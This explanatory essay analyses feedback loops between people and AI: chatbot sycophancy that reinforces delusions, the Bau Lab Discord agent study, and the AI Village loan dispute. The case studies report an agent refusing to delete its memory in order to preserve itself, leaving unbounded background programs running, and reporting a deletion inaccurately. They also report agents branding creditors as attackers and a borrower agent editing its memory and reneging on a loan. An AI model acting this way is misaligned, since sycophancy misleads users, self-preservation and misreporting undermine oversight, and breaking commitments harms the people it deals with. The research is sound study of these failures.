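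The table gives the average estimates. The columns for the first three turns, calculated from β and λ, show how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds that each of the receiver's next three messages is delusional. The last column gives the average influence over all the messages in the logs.

| Path | Strength β | Half-life in turns | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Average in the logs |
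|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

If a conversation has no earlier delusional messages, a typical chatbot message has about a 7 per cent chance of being delusional. One delusional message from the person raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional to about 21 per cent. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance that the person's next message is delusional from about 5 to 8 per cent.

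The person's push starts out stronger but fades faster. The two are equal after k turns, when 5.68·e^(−1.51k) = 1.25·e^(−0.86k), so

k = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3 turns.

From the third turn onwards, the chatbot's effect on the person is larger than the person's effect on the chatbot, but both are tiny by then. Over all later turns combined, one delusional message from the person adds about 1.6 to the log-odds that the chatbot's messages are delusional, while one from the chatbot adds about 0.9 to the log-odds for the person's messages. The chatbots still had more influence on average, at 0.38 against 0.24, mainly because they produced delusional messages almost twice as often. The uncertainty ranges of these averages overlap, so the difference may not be real.

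### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbot's earlier messages had by far the largest average influence on its later ones. This influence averaged 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that a reply is delusional, and in about a quarter of replies it multiplied the odds by more than seven. People's earlier messages had an influence that strong on only 2.8 per cent of their own messages.

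Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, which Mehta and colleagues associate with the two paths between person and chatbot, where the chatbot mirrors the person and the person takes encouragement from it. On this reading, a less sycophantic chatbot could still keep a delusion going because it reads its own earlier replies and stays consistent with them. The researchers therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false, as well as whether it avoids endorsing it in the first place. This seems right, because a test that always starts with a clean conversation would miss the chatbot's influence on itself, which was the strongest path in these logs.

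The 1.09 figure is weaker evidence about the cause. Part of it reflects how often the chatbot makes delusional statements, since making more of them gives it more to be consistent with. Each delusional chatbot message adds a total of about 4.0 log-odds to the chatbot's own later messages, compared with about 3.0 for a person's message and their own later messages, so the difference per message is much smaller than the difference in averages. A long discussion of one strange theory would also produce runs of delusional replies even if the chatbot responded only to the topic and not to its own earlier replies.

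Sycophancy may also contribute to the self-influence path. Moore and colleagues found signs of it in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, including 37.5 per cent that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. A chatbot that stays in a role because the user enjoys it is being sycophantic as well as consistent, but the model would count this persistence as self-influence.

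The model also resets every influence to zero when a new conversation starts, though people sometimes carried material over from the old one. One user maintained a memory file by hand, asking for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasting it into one new conversation after another, and revising it along the way. The chatbot then said the message had caused "emergent behavior". The estimates can't show how much such carry-over, or the beliefs a person brought back the next day, strengthened a loop.

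### Why influence in both directions need not mean growth

Mehta and colleagues describe the pushes as accumulating, because a new one often arrives before the last has faded. But even if the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, its influence on the person would level off at about 0.92 log-odds, or two and a half times the original odds. A steady timer's influence on an agent levels off in the same way.

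The average estimates give a rough figure for the gain. If the two sides take turns and there is no chance variation, the model settles with about 12 per cent of the chatbot's messages and 6 per cent of the person's being delusional. Near that level, each extra delusional message leads directly to about 0.47 more, from either side, so the increase dies out. Without the chatbot's influence on the person, the figure would be 0.43, so in this calculation most of the persistence comes from the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages.

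Some of the loops in the logs may still have been unstable. The figure describes an average participant, and some of the 19 conversations may have been very different. The labels also record only whether a message was delusional, so a person could become far more certain, or start acting on a belief, without any change in how often the labeller marked their messages.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or only colour them

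The main rival explanation is that these people would have developed delusions anyway, and that the chatbots only supplied the content. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions. They see AI psychosis as a modern form of a familiar illness, but accept that a system that responds may change the risk. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that some people may now build delusions by interacting with a technology, whereas earlier patients had delusions about one. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

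Mehta and colleagues tested the rival explanation, that the chatbot only echoed the person, by removing the chatbot-to-person path and refitting the model. If that explanation were right, the chatbot's messages should not help predict what the person says next, once the person's own earlier messages are taken into account. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, was −128,698.67 with the path and −130,192.91 without it. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, about 2,988. Because the full model has three extra parameters, a useless path would push this statistic above about 16 less than one time in a thousand.

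The improvement is that large mostly because there are so many messages. Spread over the 180,921 messages that people sent, it raises the probability of each correct label by about 0.8 per cent, so the path clearly improves the predictions, but only slightly.

The chatbot's messages could also help predict the person's messages without influencing them. Suppose someone is becoming ill and drops a hint that the labeller misses. The chatbot responds to the hint with an openly delusional message, and the person's next message is openly delusional too. The chatbot's reply then predicts the person's message, though the illness may have produced it. A bad night or an argument at home could have a similar effect. The labeller also had the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to mark the person's next message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge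 that prediction over time does not prove cause, and that their model treats the labels as error-free.

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had triggered symptoms in only three, all previously healthy. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion.

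These proportions favour a middle position, in which chatbots mostly make an existing illness worse. They can't be used to test that link, though, because Bergson and colleagues chose the 28 patients whose notes already connected chatbot use to worse psychosis. Seventeen of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, when a cause is especially hard to tell from an early symptom. The study's closest category to mutual reinforcement was harmful stories that a patient and a chatbot develop together over many exchanges. No patient fell into it, but a clinician's note would rarely record a conversation in enough detail to show such a story.

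The first published clinical case is similarly ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues report that the patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot, and either change could be the cause.

A direct experiment on delusions would be unethical, but Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran a harmless one on ordinary false beliefs. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot showed them another example. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the chatbot.

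| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Examples picked at random | 29.5% |
| Told to choose examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Told to choose examples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the sycophantic versions did. People were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the difference between 5.9 and 29.5 per cent is an effect of the chatbot rather than of who chose to use it. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since people did no worse with the enthusiastic version than with the ordinary one. The experiment lasted about five minutes and concerned number sequences, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot could bring on psychosis. It does show that chatbots can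 do more than reflect what people already believe.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

A person does not have to reason badly to be misled in this way. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user wants to know whether a statement, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the simulation it is true, and the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

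1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random and truthfully.
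4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the report is honest.

The chatbot's only aim is to please the user in the current round. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot. The rate was clearly higher even at π = 0.1, and it rose with π to reach one half when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

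Some arithmetic shows where the growth comes from. Each report multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a user who starts at 50 per cent reaches 99 per cent certainty after 12 more reports one way than the other. If p is the user's current belief in the truth, the next report supports the truth with probability

π·p + (1 − π)·0.6.

Sycophancy creates feedback because what the user hears depends on what the user already believes. A report is more likely to mislead than to be accurate when the user's belief in the truth, p, is below 0.6 − 0.1/π, where π is the probability that a report is sycophantic. At π = 0.8, this tipping point is 47.5 per cent. If the first report is misleading, the user's belief falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and later reports tend to lower it further. If the first report is accurate, belief rises to 60 per cent, and sycophancy then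 tends to strengthen the true belief. When π is below one-sixth, there is no tipping point, and the user becomes certain of a falsehood only through a chance run of misleading reports, which sycophancy makes more likely.

The researchers also tried a chatbot that invented random claims regardless of the user's opinion, which removes p from the formula and breaks the feedback loop. Users still sometimes became certain of the falsehood, but at every level of π above zero this happened less often than with the sycophantic chatbot. In the simulation, then, feedback added to the harm done by false information.

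Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief over many users stays constant if a chatbot draws its examples from whichever hypothesis the user has just stated, and users state hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. This is because users then see each kind of example exactly as often as they expect. But a single user who keeps stating the same hypothesis becomes steadily surer of it, so the average could stay constant while individuals move to opposite extremes.

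### Two remedies for the simulated user

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues simulated a factual sycophant, which reports only true evidence but picks whichever piece best suits the user. False certainty became less common but still rose with π. The tipping point explains both results. At π = 0.8, the tipping point falls from 47.5 to 24 per cent, so a user reaches it after three more misleading reports than accurate ones, rather than one more. A user who reaches it is still likely to become certain of the false belief, even though all the evidence is true.

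Another remedy is to warn people. The researchers gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot works and let the user estimate π during the conversation. The risk fell sharply, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 it was still higher than with an honest chatbot. When π was higher, the user noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the reports.

Even with both remedies combined, the risk was higher than with an honest chatbot when π was 0.2 or more. An informed user was more vulnerable to the factual sycophant than to the one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to spot.

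The remaining risk for an informed user is small, though, because someone who reasons correctly and understands the source cannot often be 99 per cent sure of something false. If every level of sycophancy is equally likely, probability theory limits the chance of this to 1 in 99. The word "ideal" in the title therefore doesn't quite fit the first user, who reasoned perfectly but from the mistaken belief that the chatbot was honest.

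Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who had delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Their transcripts show that both men came to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

### A model with two stable beliefs

In the simulation, the same chatbot can lead similar users to opposite certainties. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe this as a system with two resting points. Their variable H is the log-odds that the user gives to the false belief, so it is zero at 50 per cent and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. It changes according to

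dH/dt = aH − r₂·e^H + r₁·e^(−H) − r₂ + r₁.

Here r₁ is the user's own tendency to move towards the false belief, and r₂ is the tendency to move away from it. The gain a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys the flattery, like the product bc in the linear model. Without a chatbot, a is zero and belief settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

If r₁ and r₂ both equal r, the equation simplifies to dH/dt = aH − 2r·sinh H. For small H, sinh H is close to H, so a slight leaning grows if a is greater than 2r and shrinks otherwise. For large H, sinh H increases much faster than H, so the leaning stops growing. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the user ends up giving the false belief a probability of about 84 or 16 per cent, depending on which way they first leaned.

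Most users presumably lean towards reality. With r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, a user alone settles at 40 per cent. As a rises, this resting point moves closer to the truth. When a reaches about 1.7, a second resting point appears on the delusional side. At a = 2, the resting points are at about 7 and 84 per cent, with a dividing line at 61 per cent. A mild suspicion fades, but a shock that pushes the user past the dividing line leads to a lasting false belief.

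In the model, steady outside evidence against the delusion subtracts from dH/dt, and in this example the delusional resting point vanishes once the subtraction exceeds about 0.33. Weaker evidence only makes the user somewhat less certain. Stronger evidence has to last until belief falls below 61 per cent, after which the user continues towards the truth without it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that when a chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, the evidence becomes part of the feedback and adds to the gain, so requiring the chatbot to cite real sources may not help.

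Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equation to any conversations, and nobody has measured *a* or either rate for a real person. The chat-log estimates offer a partial comparison. With average values, the chat-log model has only one resting level, where about 12 per cent of the chatbot's messages are delusional. If the chatbot's influence on itself is one standard deviation higher, as estimated across the 19 participants, the model also has a second resting level, where about 94 per cent of the chatbot's messages are delusional but only about 16 per cent of the person's are. In this calculation, the chatbot is the main reason the conversation stays stuck, and the person would need to interrupt it or start a new one without pasting in the old one.

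## Escalation between researchers and agents on a shared Discord server

On a shared server, anyone in the channel can reinforce a feedback loop or interrupt it, whereas in a private chat only the two parties can. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, put six AI agents on Discord in February 2026, and twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks. In the clearest case of escalation that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher got an agent to make larger and larger concessions by rejecting each one. They also describe two exchanges between agents that looked like runaway loops. In both cases, people at first overestimated how long the agents could keep going by themselves.

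### Six agents and twenty researchers

Four of the six agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Each agent ran around the clock and had its own virtual machine, email account and memory files. Each agent's owner had set it up and could change its permissions, but other researchers could talk to it in the same channels. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, the agents had instructions to help any researcher who asked.

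The researchers studied OpenClaw agents in a setting with several users at once, which the agents are not meant for, according to OpenClaw's own security guidance. An agent in this setting has to work out whose wishes count. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. This encourages escalation, because a person who gets nowhere with a mild request has a reason to make a stronger one.

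The agents also rewrote their own notes often. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits that three of them made to text files in 22 days, including 71 to their long-term memory files. Even so, Shapira and colleagues describe the agents' memory between sessions as fairly unreliable.

Much of the provocation was deliberate. Shapira and colleagues encouraged participants to try to break the agents, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often. The cases can therefore help explain how a loop forms, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

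### A complaint about a public post

At the start of the study, the researchers gave the agents the names of other lab members and told them to send greeting emails. One agent, Ash, later posted about this outreach on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected in a public Discord channel and called the post a violation of privacy. Ash apologised and offered to redact the name or remove the whole list.

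This was a proportionate remedy, but the researcher dismissed it and made a series of further demands.

| The researcher's demand | The agent's response |
|---|---|
| Show the full document | Showed it |
| Delete all the researchers' names from memory | Removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory and daily notes |
| Show the long-term memory file | Refused, but offered a record of what it had removed |
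| Delete the whole memory file | Offered to do so, then called the demand disproportionate and withdrew the offer |
| Leave the server | Agreed |

The agent first offered to change one name and eventually agreed to leave the server, where other people were still trying to use it. The order of events clearly shows escalation, but it doesn't measure loop gain, because nobody can say how many times larger leaving a server is than deleting some notes, and because the agent resisted two of the demands.

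### What kept the demands growing

The agent treated each rejection as a request for a bigger remedy, even when the researcher insisted that no remedy could undo the harm. It did not ask whether the demands had become unreasonable. Shapira and colleagues conclude that it confused making amends with obeying the person it had wronged.

The researcher did not have to become any angrier for this to work. Steady pushes from a timer level off in the linear model because their effect fades, but a rejected offer doesn't fade. It sets the minimum that the next offer has to beat. If the first offer has size m and each rejection adds a step of size s, the offer after k rejections is

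m + k·s,

which keeps rising for as long as the rejections continue. This growth is linear, whereas an unstable loop in the linear model grows exponentially. It also needs someone to keep rejecting the offers. A person who only wanted the name removed could have accepted the first offer and ended the exchange, but this researcher was dismissing offers on purpose to see how far the agent would go.

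The agent's statements gave the researcher more to object to. The agent said it had deleted the memory and "the record is gone", although the names remained in the conversation it was still reading. After it withdrew its offer to delete the whole file, the researcher accused it of lying again. A second researcher then noticed that the agent had admitted in a separate private conversation that it knew the person whose details it had supposedly deleted.

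The agent correctly explained the difference between its memory files and its current conversation, but by then the explanation looked evasive. Shapira and colleagues point out that each statement was defensible alone, but together they made a credible case for dishonesty. This part of the exchange was a feedback loop in which an inexact assurance gave people a reason to distrust the agent, they made another demand, and the agent responded with another assurance. The agent might have weakened the loop by saying at the start that it had removed the name from its notes but that the name would remain in the current conversation.

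The agent also could not mute a conversation. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it replied again when someone new addressed it. It had promised to leave, but only a server administrator could remove it. While it waited, its continued presence became a new grievance for the researcher, who objected to its answering other people and said, "The longer you stay, the more violated I feel."

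Shapira and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail in this situation without an explicit way to opt out of responding. That seems right about the agent's announcements, which it had no way to enforce. But a better-calibrated agent could have avoided promising to leave, or checked with its owner first.

On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues summarise the episode as an agent giving in after more than twelve principled refusals. In the paper's detailed account, however, the agent offered a remedy immediately and announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding. The two accounts call for different solutions. More persistence is what an agent needs if it holds out and is eventually worn down, but one that starts conceding at once needs a way to judge when it has conceded enough.

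Shapira and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause was training that rewards helpfulness and responsiveness to distress. One of the researchers told Northeastern University that these qualities had become "mechanisms of exploitation". The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on one episode with one model, and the study has no comparison case. Researchers could test it by making the same demands of an agent that had done nothing wrong. If that agent conceded just as much, persistence alone, without guilt, would explain the result.

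### Where the agent stopped conceding

The researcher later offered to forgive the agent if it deleted its entire memory file. The agent refused, saying this would require it to "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused when several participants pressed it, including another agent that reasonably argued that wiping a memory is not the same as death.

The agent's concessions did have an odd limit. It protected its memory file but was willing to leave the server and stop helping everyone else there. Shapira and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy in which the agent would negotiate over its presence but not over the continuity of its identity. They use such language as shorthand for behaviour and make no claim about what the agent experienced. A limit like this can stop a loop from growing forever and still not prevent the damage done before the loop reaches it.

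After the agent had spent more than an hour committing to leave, its owner intervened and told it that this was its own server and that it should kick out whoever wanted it gone. The agent immediately replied that it would stay.

The agent obeyed one message from its owner over an hour of pressure from other people. The message damped the escalation very strongly, and it came from someone who had not been part of the exchange. The agent would probably have obeyed it even if the complaint had been entirely fair and the remedy modest, so its obedience is not evidence that it had recognised the demands as excessive. Taken literally, the message was also an instruction to expel a person whose privacy the agent had violated. An owner's override can end an escalation without resolving the grievance behind it, and it works only if the owner is watching.

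### An apparent loop between two agents

Owners can also intervene when there is no runaway loop. In the earlier false alarm, a panicked owner took an agent called Flux offline because of an exchange that a user had been prompting every few messages.

A little arithmetic shows how occasional prompts can make a fading exchange look endless. Suppose each message has a 70 per cent chance of drawing a reply from the other agent. Left alone, one message would lead to an average of

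1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

messages, counting the first, and then the exchange would stop. If a person restarts it every time it flags, it can run all day, although the gain is only 0.7. The probability is invented, but the pattern matches what the participants found.

Taking an agent offline could not have revealed the cause, because doing so ends any exchange between two agents, whatever is sustaining it. The owner could have learned more by asking everyone in the channel to stay silent for a few minutes.

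Shapira and colleagues then tried four ways to create a loop deliberately. First, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, decided the files were stable, and stopped.

In the second attempt, the researcher asked the agent to write the time of its latest check into a file and then monitor that file, so that every check would change it. The agent started two background programs to do this, neither with a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down. It left the two programs running anyway and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

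For the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion on its own, and the exchange ended after about six minutes.

These attempts suggest that a missing stopping condition was a bigger problem than any tendency of the agents to provoke each other. The same problem appeared in routine work, when an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. The agent needed a record of its past actions to stop, although memory can also make a loop more persistent.

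### The relay that lasted an hour

In the fourth attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux to act as relays: whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher opened with a question about how agents coordinate. The agents then designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

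Shapira and colleagues originally reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In their revised account, which links to the raw logs, it lasted about one hour on 8 February, and the agents then stopped their own relay jobs. The revision includes no token total and no explanation of why the agents stopped.

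The nine-day figure is therefore wrong. The study ended on 17 February, nine days after the relay began, so the researchers may have assumed that the relay was still running. On *Suggestions*, a public page for corrections to the paper, Bau Lab invites readers to discuss errors it has found by comparing the paper's claims with the logs. Checking the logs is especially useful here because a scheduled job can exist for days after the conversation it was supposed to continue has ended.

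Even nine days of messages would have shown only that the exchange persisted. The researcher asked for one reply to each message, so if both agents complied perfectly, the gain in the number of messages would be exactly one and the exchange would continue at a steady rate. If either agent sometimes missed a message, the exchange would eventually stop, unless a scheduled check picked up the missed message later.

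If a third agent joined and all three had instructions to answer every message from the others, each message would draw two replies, and each of those would draw two more. The tenth round would contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages. In general, n agents with this instruction have a gain of n − 1, so two agents are exactly at the threshold and three are well past it. In practice, limits on posting and processing would slow the growth, but an owner who had seen two agents relay messages harmlessly could be badly surprised by the effect of adding a third.

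The original total also does not show whether the relay grew. Using 60,000 tokens over nine days averages about 6,700 a day, or 280 an hour, which is less than a page of text. If the agents had used the same number in one hour, the rate would have been 1,000 a minute, or 216 times higher. The mistake about duration therefore greatly changes how intense the exchange appears.

An average also hides any trend. Two agents that used 6,700 tokens every day for nine days would total about 60,000. So would two agents that used 117 tokens on the first day and doubled their output daily, reaching about 30,000 on the ninth. Detecting a similar trend in an hour-long relay would require the number of messages in each minute and their lengths. The study reports neither, and the coordination protocol is not a substitute, because two agents can build up a long document while writing at a constant rate.

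## The AI Village loan dispute: agents who took creditors' messages for an attack

On the Discord server, one message from an owner ended an escalation that other people had kept going for more than an hour. In the AI Village, dozens of people wrote to an agent about a loan it owed, and the agents treated the messages as part of an attack.

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village as a public experiment every weekday since 1 April 2025. Models from several companies work on goals that the organisers set. Each has its own computer, internet access, email account and memory, and they all talk in a group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that it has since grown to 27 working eight hours a day.

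### How summaries lose doubts

An agent in the Village sees its own memory, recent events, and some instructions from the organisers. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that after every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the software prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, adds this note to the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, and the shortened version carries over from one goal to the next. According to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*, the agent of that name averages 106 computer actions an hour, so it would write a new note about every 23 minutes.

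Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes two ways this goes wrong. An agent may forget something and repeat the work, or it may remember a conclusion but forget how unsure it was, which is harder to notice. Within a session, agents often catch such mistakes by checking the log of their own actions. But after several summaries, only the conclusion is left, and it reads like a settled fact. One agent wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

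An agent can even come to treat something it made up as fact this way. When the OpenAI model o3 got stuck while opening a Twitter account, it made up a placeholder name and password. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suspected that o3 would later forget that such details were fake. She compared it with the Village's other agents and found that it did this a lot.

Summarising a judgement in memory can make an agent much more confident in it without any new evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent is 70 per cent sure a message is a scam (odds of 7 to 3). It writes "scam attempt" in its memory, and in the next session it treats the note as 99 per cent certain (odds of 99 to 1). The odds have risen by a factor of about 42, which would normally take more than five pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, to justify.

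The full record still exists. An agent can ask a question about any period of the Village's history, and another AI will read the chat from that period and answer. According to Kozobarich, though, the agents write long records and rarely go back to them, and the search tool has not changed this much.

### How people could take part

Between April and August 2025, anyone watching the Village could post in its group chat. Binksmith recalls that people helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The organisers then closed the chat to the public to see what the agents did on their own.

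As of August 2026, people could still watch the agents live, including their reasoning, and write to them by email or on other websites. *A call for experiments in LLM villages* (Carrigan, 2026) describes a conversation with one agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which runs a newsletter on Substack. The agents needed the organisers' approval to contact a person, but not to answer someone who had written to them first, so a conversation started by a person could continue without review. The organisers typically sent only one to four steering messages a week.

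### The loan and the break-in

Manifold Markets is a website where people bet play money, called mana (Ṁ), on future events. In the summer of 2026 the organisers told Claude Opus 4.6 to make as much mana as it could. The agent started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary written by another model that may contain errors. It bet the loan on tennis, according to the title of a first-person post listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. It then discovered that it had imagined two Grand Slam victories by the player it was backing.

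Two other agents played important parts in what followed. Claude Opus 4.5 carried messages between the borrower and people on Manifold. GLM-5.2, whose goal was to maximise "AI wellbeing in the world", took on the job of looking after the borrower.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, is the most detailed account and quotes the Village's logs and links to its recordings. floomf2653 warns that the times may be off by a few minutes. The account dates the wellbeing agent's monitoring to 5 August in one place, but the time codes in the links fall on 6 August, which also fits the other events. All times here are Pacific.

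| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The borrower says it fully intends to repay the loan |
| 6 August, 11:51 a.m. | The borrower notes that the loan is due the next day and that its money is tied up in bets |
| 1:55 p.m. | The messenger asks three people to send money. Someone breaks into the borrower's account and takes most of its available mana, and the messenger tells the three people not to send any |
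| 2:24 p.m. | An intermediary asks, through the messenger, for the borrower to send all its mana to the creditor. The borrower refuses to act on a relayed message |
| 3:16 p.m. | The intermediary has now made the request directly. The wellbeing agent calls this instance 58 of "Pattern 14", the agents' label for attempts to manipulate them |
| 3:24 p.m. | The wellbeing agent identifies a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warns the other agents |
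| 3:57 p.m. | The borrower edits its memory file, where an instruction to ignore spam becomes "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
| 7 August, 9:42 a.m. | The messenger finds messages it does not remember sending and suspects a hack |
| 12:07 p.m. | The borrower says it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount |

The row on the 5 August promise comes from the borrower's later account. The other rows come from log entries that floomf2653 quotes or links to.

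The three people in the supposed campaign were the intermediary, the creditor (who had used the word "scam"), and one other person who urged repayment. The logs contain their messages, but "coordinated" was the wellbeing agent's interpretation. All three could see the unpaid loan, so they could easily have written within the same hour without consulting each other.

### How the agents' own messages became evidence

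The message that confused the messenger on 7 August was its own. The previous afternoon, it had relayed to another Manifold user the intermediary's request that the borrower send everything to the creditor. When the borrower refused, the messenger told two other people but not this user. The next morning, their chat still ended with the messenger's message about sending all the mana to the creditor. By then the agents had agreed that such requests were part of an attack, so the messenger concluded that someone had hacked or impersonated it.

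The wellbeing agent accepted this conclusion, and three agents drafted a public post that listed the alleged impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14. The logs do not support the allegation, since they show the messenger sending the message. The agents were therefore using one of their own messages, sent a day earlier, as evidence against the people on the other side of the dispute. floomf2653's explanation for the messenger's mistake is an inference, though a convincing one.

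The agents also misread some of the payments. Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message, and the recipient gets the money. In their draft, the agents described dozens of Ṁ10 payments and one of Ṁ5,000 as a community spontaneously restoring the borrower's balance to more than Ṁ5,800. According to floomf2653, the people who paid were telling the borrower to repay the loan, and the person who sent Ṁ5,000 asked it to use that money for the repayment. The agents had earlier treated the same messages as part of the pressure campaign. The two readings contradict each other, but under both of them the borrower did not have to repay anything. The borrower had said repayment would cost Ṁ5,150, which it could now afford by the agents' own figures.

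### What turned the borrower against repaying

The observer argues that the break-in, the warning about a campaign and the memory edit led directly to the refusal. On this account, the edit was probably when the borrower stopped connecting repayment with honesty and began to see it as giving in to coercion. From then on, the borrower treated arguments for repaying as pressure, so even an offer that would have made it money could not persuade it.

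The order of events fits this explanation. Shortly before the edit, the borrower had sent Ṁ100 as a first payment, and earlier that day it had considered selling its tennis bets at a loss to raise the rest. The wellbeing agent had also advised it to make clear that it was not sending mana to the creditor. The edit came 33 minutes after the warning about a campaign and used similar language.

But the edit could also record a decision that the borrower had already made for another reason. When the borrower refused on 7 August, it said that repaying would "directly contradict my goal" of making mana. It had the same goal when it promised to repay, so the goal alone cannot explain the change. By then, however, its tennis bets had gone wrong, and repaying would have taken nearly everything it had. According to AI Digest, the borrower also bet against its own repayment in a Manifold market, and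 from then on it stood to gain by not paying.

Both explanations may be partly right, and a replay could help separate them. Researchers could restore the borrower's memory from 3 p.m. on 6 August, run it many times with and without the wellbeing agent's warnings, and compare how often it repaid. Without such a test, they can only infer the warning's effect on the decision.

The larger loop is also inferred. According to floomf2653, the borrower resisted, more messages followed, the agents recorded these as further instances of the pattern, and the longer list supported further resistance. Most of the senders had a financial stake in repayment and could watch the borrower's reasoning live, so a private thought about not paying could move the betting and prompt more messages within minutes.

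The instance number is a running total, so its rise from 58 to 66 isn't evidence of growth. The loan was also due on 7 August, and creditors tend to write more often around a deadline, whatever the borrower has said. To estimate the gain, someone would have to show that each refusal drew more messages than the deadline alone would have, and that each message made another refusal more likely.

### The case for the agents' caution

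The agents had good reason to be suspicious, because the break-in was real. AI Digest reports that someone found the borrower's access token, which works like a password, in a publicly readable file and took Ṁ1,765. The mana was returned. According to floomf2653, people later judged the hack to be "white hat", meaning it was done to expose a weakness rather than to steal, but the borrower could not have known this at the time.

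Half an hour after the break-in, a third party passed on a request to send everything to someone else. Refusing until the requester made contact directly was sensible, because a fraudster would ask for much the same thing. The observer also accepts that some messages were plainly malicious, and that so many arriving so quickly could reasonably have looked like an organised attack.

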